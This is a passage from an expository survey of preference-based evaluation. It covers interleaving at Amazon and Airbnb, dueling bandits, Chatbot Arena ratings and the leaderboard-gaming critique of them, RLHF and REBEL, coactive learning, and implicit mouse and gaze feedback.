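The corrected method can also fail. Suppose A returns (x, a, b, y), B returns (c, y, a, b), and shoppers want only x and y. B wins, even though A offers both products and B only one. A ranks a and b higher than B does, so the method reduces A's credit to offset the extra chances this gave it, although nobody wanted either product. Bi and colleagues thought such cases were too unusual to matter much in practice. Ten correct results are consistent with that view, though they acknowledged that ten is a small number.

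### Many rankers, and the size of an effect

A follow-up paper, *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023), addressed how to order many rankers and how to translate an interleaving result into business terms. The team compared all 45 pairs of ten rankers, drew an arrow from winner to loser for each statistically significant result, and looked for cycles, which would mean that preferences aren't transitive. They found none, and the rankers fell into five tiers. They estimated that A/B tests would have taken more than three times as long and 2.5 times the traffic.

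Comparing ten rankers tests transitivity better than Bing's single set of three, because ten rankers form 120 such sets. To limit false alarms across the 45 comparisons, the team counted a result only if its p-value was below about 0.002, so the test would probably have missed a circular preference among nearly equal rankers.

To estimate the size of an effect, the team used 75 interleaving experiments with matching A/B tests. They fitted a straight line through zero to convert interleaving results into A/B results, giving less weight to noisier measurements. For one new ranker, the line predicted a change of −0.32% in a measure of user activity, with a 95% interval from −0.43% to −0.21%. The A/B test gave −0.15%, with an interval from −0.42% to 0.12%. The intervals overlap, and interleaving used only 1.15% as much data as the A/B test. But the A/B interval is wide enough to include zero,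 so the overlap is only weak evidence that the prediction was accurate.

### Airbnb's competitive pairs

User preference is harder to measure at Airbnb than at a search engine because the event that matters is a booking, and users typically travel about twice a year and may search for days before they book. The system in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* is a variant of team-draft interleaving with one coin toss per search. Each round compares the next available listing from each ranker. If the listings differ, they form a "competitive pair", and the coin toss decides which goes first. If they are the same, the listing joins the merged list and is not assigned to either team.

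For example, if the current ranker returns (a, b, c, d, e) and the new one returns (b, c, a, f, g), the merged list is a, b, c, d, f when the current ranker goes first. Here a competes with b and d competes with f, while c counts for neither ranker. A booking counts for every search in which the guest saw that listing during the experiment, and the guest is taken to prefer the ranker with more wins.

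In one check, the engineers built a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. Interleaving detected the harm using one day of data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks. Across 29 changes tested both ways, the two methods agreed on the direction 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. That agreement rate is well below Amazon's ten out of ten, though it comes from a larger set of changes.

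The engineers judged the fidelity problem negligible, though it does arise in their system. If one ranker places a listing second and the other places it third, a booking may count for neither. They argued that a shift of one place hardly matters to guests. In 30 experiments with a related method, the correlation with A/B tests was 0.66 when they ignored shifts of up to two places and 0.64 when they ignored only shifts of one place. This difference is slim support, and they had no data for a version that counted every shift. The stronger evidence is that they traced no problems to this cause in over a hundred interleaving experiments.

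They did find a failure related to the 2012 warning about whole lists. One new ranker was designed to move some listings to serve a second goal while keeping bookings steady. Bookings stayed steady in the A/B test, but the new ranker clearly lost the interleaved test. It lost because guests could see its listings next to more attractive ones from the current ranker and chose those, a choice they would not have had after launch.

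For such cases Airbnb uses counterfactual evaluation. Each guest sees only one ranker's list, while the system computes the other's in the background. When the guest books, the system checks which ranker placed that listing higher. One measure of this kind produced the paper's largest gain over A/B tests, about 100-fold, which is twice that of interleaving. Two others produced gains of about 15-fold and 23-fold. This method can also mislead, because both rankers use live data about the same guest. If one ranker makes better use of that data, it benefits from clicks that the other ranker's list produced.

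### Why A/B tests remain the last step

Both companies use interleaving to choose candidates and A/B tests to decide what to launch. At Airbnb, a check against past data takes an hour or two but is often inaccurate, and an A/B test takes weeks. The engineers use interleaving between these two steps and report that they can now test more ideas and that more of their A/B tests succeed.

The main reason to keep A/B tests is that they show people the results they would get if the change were launched. An interleaved test measures reactions to a mixed list that exists only during the test. At Airbnb, the search results also feed a map, which a merged list could disrupt. Companies also need to know how much a change is worth, since a small gain may not justify the cost. Amazon's conversion line helps estimate this, but it depends on past A/B tests and would need new ones to stay accurate.

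An 82% agreement rate between interleaving and A/B tests would be a poor basis for a launch decision. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the A/B test, since small effects are hard to measure with either method. At Amazon, Bi and colleagues found that the two methods disagreed about the direction of an effect in their 75 pairs roughly as often as random noise would predict.

### Search without a list of results

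Interleaving is still used where systems produce lists that can be merged. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes a test on GESIS Search, a social science search service that recommends similar datasets. The researchers used team-draft interleaving to compare five recommender systems in all ten pairings. They adjusted the significance threshold for the number of comparisons, so the strongest result needed a p-value below 0.001.

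Web search is moving away from the plain list of results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman (2026) found that Google placed an AI-written overview above the ordinary results for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries. Users who get what they need from the overview have no reason to click, so the 2012 concern about answers without clicks now applies to a large share of searches. An interleaved test of the results underneath would mainly record clicks from people whom the overview didn't satisfy, and they may not be typical.

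The overview itself is harder to interleave. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) point out that these systems combine information from several pages into a single response, which can change from one run to the next. Alternating sentences from two such responses would produce a text that neither system wrote and that might contradict itself. An operator could interleave the source pages before the model writes the response, but it would then be unclear which page had satisfied the reader.

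*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an evaluation method for AI search that relies on comparison, as interleaving does, but doesn't merge the results. Annotators see a query and two complete answers, and decide which is better or whether the two are comparable. This avoids having to divide credit within an answer. But the annotators, like relevance judges, have to guess what the person who typed the query wanted.

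## Comparing language models by user preference

Testing every pair of systems takes many more tests as the number of systems grows, and each test shows somebody results from a system that may be bad. In 2009, Yisong Yue, Joachims and colleagues framed this as a mathematical question, the dueling bandits problem. In the classic bandit problem, the bandits are slot machines, and a gambler looks for the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. An interleaved search gives the same kind of evidence about two rankers.

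The goal is to find the best system while showing users as little of the worse ones as possible. Suppose users prefer ranker A, the best, to B 60% of the time and to C 70% of the time. B then falls short of an even split with A by 0.1, and C by 0.2. A common measure, called regret, adds the shortfalls of the two rankers being compared, so comparing B with C adds 0.3, comparing A with B adds 0.1, and showing only A adds nothing. An algorithm has to incur some regret to discover that A is best, but a good one soon shows only A.

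A simple strategy is to keep a current favorite and compare it with each of the other rankers. The algorithm drops a ranker once the favorite is clearly better, and replaces the favorite with any ranker that clearly beats it. It never retests rankers that lost to an earlier favorite. This saves many comparisons, but it is safe only if preferences are transitive, as they seemed to be among Amazon's ten rankers.

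### Voting on answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in April 2023, ranks language models by a similar comparison. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

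The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. On the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 200 points above should win about 76%. A program looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they share, but this relies on the margins adding up as the formula requires. In the Bing tests they didn't quite, although the order of the rankers held.

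Chiang and colleagues' system resembles interleaving and dueling bandits in its design, but they cite nothing by Joachims or Yue, though they do cite one paper on dueling bandits and a survey of methods for learning to rank. Their aim also differs, because they want a rating for every model and don't try to spare visitors bad answers. Their program favors pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on past votes, 4,400 votes on pairs chosen this way estimated the win rates as precisely as 6,800 votes on random pairs.

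Developers also train models on such comparisons, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to score the chosen answer higher. The usual training rule applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores and minimizes

−log [1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))]

where r is the score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, while keeping it fairly close to its original behavior. The Ranking SVM of 2002 also learned scores from pairs, with a different penalty for getting a pair wrong. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, a paper Joachims co-wrote, point out that this training can be seen as a case of dueling bandits.

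### The Arena and the four conditions of 2003

The Arena is a blind test, as Joachims wanted. It hides the models' names until after the vote and filters out conversations that mention them.

It does less well at resisting biases that have nothing to do with quality. A bias toward the answer on the left is harmless if each model appears equally often on both sides. A preference for long or polished answers is harder to deal with, because a model's answers are just as long and polished on either side. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) cites several studies, including one by the Arena's operators, for the claim that preference-based scores often reward length, style and flattery. Search results have a similar problem when an attractive summary leads to a poor page.

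The Arena doesn't meet the condition that a test should barely change the user's experience. Joachims rejected side-by-side rankings in 2003 because people don't search that way. Similarly, people don't normally ask two chatbots the same question and grade the answers. The Arena's visitors may also be unusual, since Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

Merging two language models' answers would make the test less intrusive, but, as with AI overviews in search, it would produce a text that neither model wrote. Users therefore have to vote on whole answers. One advantage is that these votes can reflect a good mix of information, which credit for single clicks misses.

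The last condition was that users' actions should reflect what they prefer. A vote is more direct evidence of preference than a click, but the voter may not need the answer and may not check it. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check the answers in a sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%.

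This is weaker support than it appears. GPT-4-Turbo won 76% to 81% of the visitors' votes and 83% to 89% of the students'. If everyone had voted at those rates regardless of the particular answers, visitors and students would still have agreed 67% to 75% of the time, leaving ties aside. The check shows that visitors can recognize a much stronger model, but it offers little evidence about close contests, which decide the top of a leaderboard.

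### When competitors choose what to report

A search company that interleaves its own rankers has no reason to cheat, but competitors on a public leaderboard gain from a high rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's rules helped some competitors get high ratings. The Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

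Picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models rated in between. The 17-point gap is well within the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. With margins of that size, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would score roughly 20 points too high. Its rating would then predict that it wins 53% of its contests against an equally good model.

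The gain is larger when the versions differ. Two versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of this gain may be deserved, though, since the company releases the version that voters like better. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

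Access to the Arena's data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts, but had limited benefit on other tasks. This suggests that a company can train a model for the Arena without making it much better in general.

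Several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The Arena's operators publicly disputed the paper's conclusions. The statistical point about picking the best score still holds, and publishing every score would address the problem.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find answers rather than how models perform in long, consequential tasks. The point about long tasks is fair, as the Arena's early conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. The claim about persuasiveness needs more evidence, because selective reporting and unequal access to data don't show that voters preferred persuasive answers to correct ones.

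### Voters who become harder to please

Joachims argued in 2002 that people's reactions are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute judgments, and the newest large study of Arena votes supports him. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models that had not changed during that time, so any change in how people voted had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

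For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Among the fourteen pairs compared often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

Models across the whole site improved, but users' absolute judgments of them hardly changed. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023. The share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Joachims thought he saw the same pattern in the LASER logs, but he had far less data.

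Harder prompts could explain some of the rise. The records contain no prompt text, so the researchers adjusted for labels of features such as difficulty and language. The rise remained, and it also appeared among votes from the same network address, which they treated as coming from the same person. But the votes are more than two years old, and people may judge today's models differently.

### How much better is the better answer?

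A vote records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method using only such votes can always pick the model a developer would prefer overall.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they supply identical votes. Any method must then choose the same model for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

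Having many people vote on the same pair doesn't solve this. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a large difference to two answers when nearly everybody prefers the same one. But the vote could be just as lopsided when one answer contains a spelling mistake as when one contains dangerous medical advice, although the medical advice matters far more.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better answer. In one experiment, they compared models that differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The two methods agreed in 88% of cases. The stated amounts are imperfect evidence because nobody had to pay them.

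The proof also applies to interleaving, with search queries in place of prompts. Suppose ranker A wins on searches about drug interactions, and ranker B wins on a slightly larger number of searches about celebrities. The preference score favors B, even if most users would give up B's improvements to get A's. Counting how many more clicks the winner received wouldn't help much, because five clicks may only mean that there was more to browse. Amazon's use of revenue adds a measure of the size of a preference, but an expensive purchase isn't always important to the shopper.

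Counting wins is safe when one ranker is better on nearly every query, or when each ranker wins the same share of the important queries as of the rest. It is risky when a change helps a few searches a lot and slightly hurts many others, as Bing's change to rare queries did.

### Joachims's work on language models

Whitfill and Slocum name REBEL among the methods their theorem covers. Gao, Chang and eight colleagues, including Joachims, introduced it in *REBEL* (2024). It trains a language model on the size of the difference in reward between two answers, not just on which answer is better. But the rewards usually come from a reward model trained only on which answer was preferred, so REBEL uses the strength of a preference without a direct measurement of it.

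At each step, the language model writes two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt, and the reward model scores both. Training then adjusts the language model to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

(1/η) × [ln(new(y)/old(y)) − ln(new(y′)/old(y′))] = r(y) − r(y′)

Here new(y) and old(y) are the chances that the model writes y after and before the step, r is the reward, and η sets how strongly rewards change the model. If η is 1 and y scores 2 points higher than y′, the odds of writing y rather than y′ should grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

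The ideal update for a single answer includes a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which no computer could calculate. The method uses a difference because the sum is the same for both answers, so subtracting one update from the other removes it. Interleaving benefits from a similar cancellation when it compares two rankers on the same person and query.

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging them against summaries written by people. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL won 70.2% of the time, and PPO, the standard method at the time, won 67.4%. REBEL's rate fell to 63.1% when training used only which of two summaries had the higher reward and ignored the size of the difference, which suggests that the size is useful information. With a larger model, REBEL and PPO were practically tied at 78.1% and 77.6%, but REBEL is simpler and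 needs less memory.

Coactive learning is closer to Joachims's work on clicks. He and Pannaga Shivaswamy proposed it in 2012, and Tucker and colleagues adapted it to language models. A model drafts a text, such as a reply to a customer, and the user corrects it before sending. The method treats the edit as evidence that the user prefers the corrected version to the draft. Users show this preference through their ordinary work, without voting, much as they do when they skip link 2 and click link 3.

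The edited text doesn't need to be perfect. The theory asks how much of the possible improvement an edit achieves:

R(edited) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best) − R(draft)]

where R is the value of a text to the user. If the draft is worth 4, the edited text 7 and the best possible text 10, then α is 0.5. Tucker and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the model's drafts fall short of the best text on average. The limit is proportional to 1/α, so edits that make half the possible improvement allow twice the shortfall of perfect ones, other things being equal.

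Their experiments compared edits with the usual choice between two drafts. GPT-4 judged the trained models against the originals:

| Task | Trained on edits | Trained on choices between drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 67.4% | 56.0% |
| Answering as a helpful assistant | 58.8% | 54.4% |

These win rates favor learning from edits, but the edits came from a second language model rather than from people. That model, already trained for the task, supplied texts slightly better than the drafts by its own measure of quality. The learner could therefore learn from a more expert writer, which it can't do by choosing between two of its own drafts. Real users may not write like experts, and they may leave a poor draft alone because they are busy, much as searchers settle for the best of a poor list. However, the method still improved the models when over a third of the edits made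 the text worse.

Joachims's papers from early 2025 include *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* and a study of college admission essays written by language models, according to his page on dblp, an index of computer science publications. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety.

### Implicit feedback from chatbot users

Most chatbot users neither edit the answers nor rate them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They cite Joachims's 2002 paper as a model and look to the way people read for a signal to replace the clicks he used. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers who were questioning chatbots, and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking.

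Programs given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked, and mouse data was especially informative for long answers, which they had to scroll. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the most useful measurements using all their data, including the cases they later tested the program on. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%.

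The team then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another language model graded the results on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average grade by 0.12 points, and predictions from text and mouse data raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' actual votes raised it by only 0.11. The researchers attribute this to their training method, which could use the confidence levels that came with the predictions but not with the votes. If they are right, some of the benefit came from the confidence levels and not from the mouse data.
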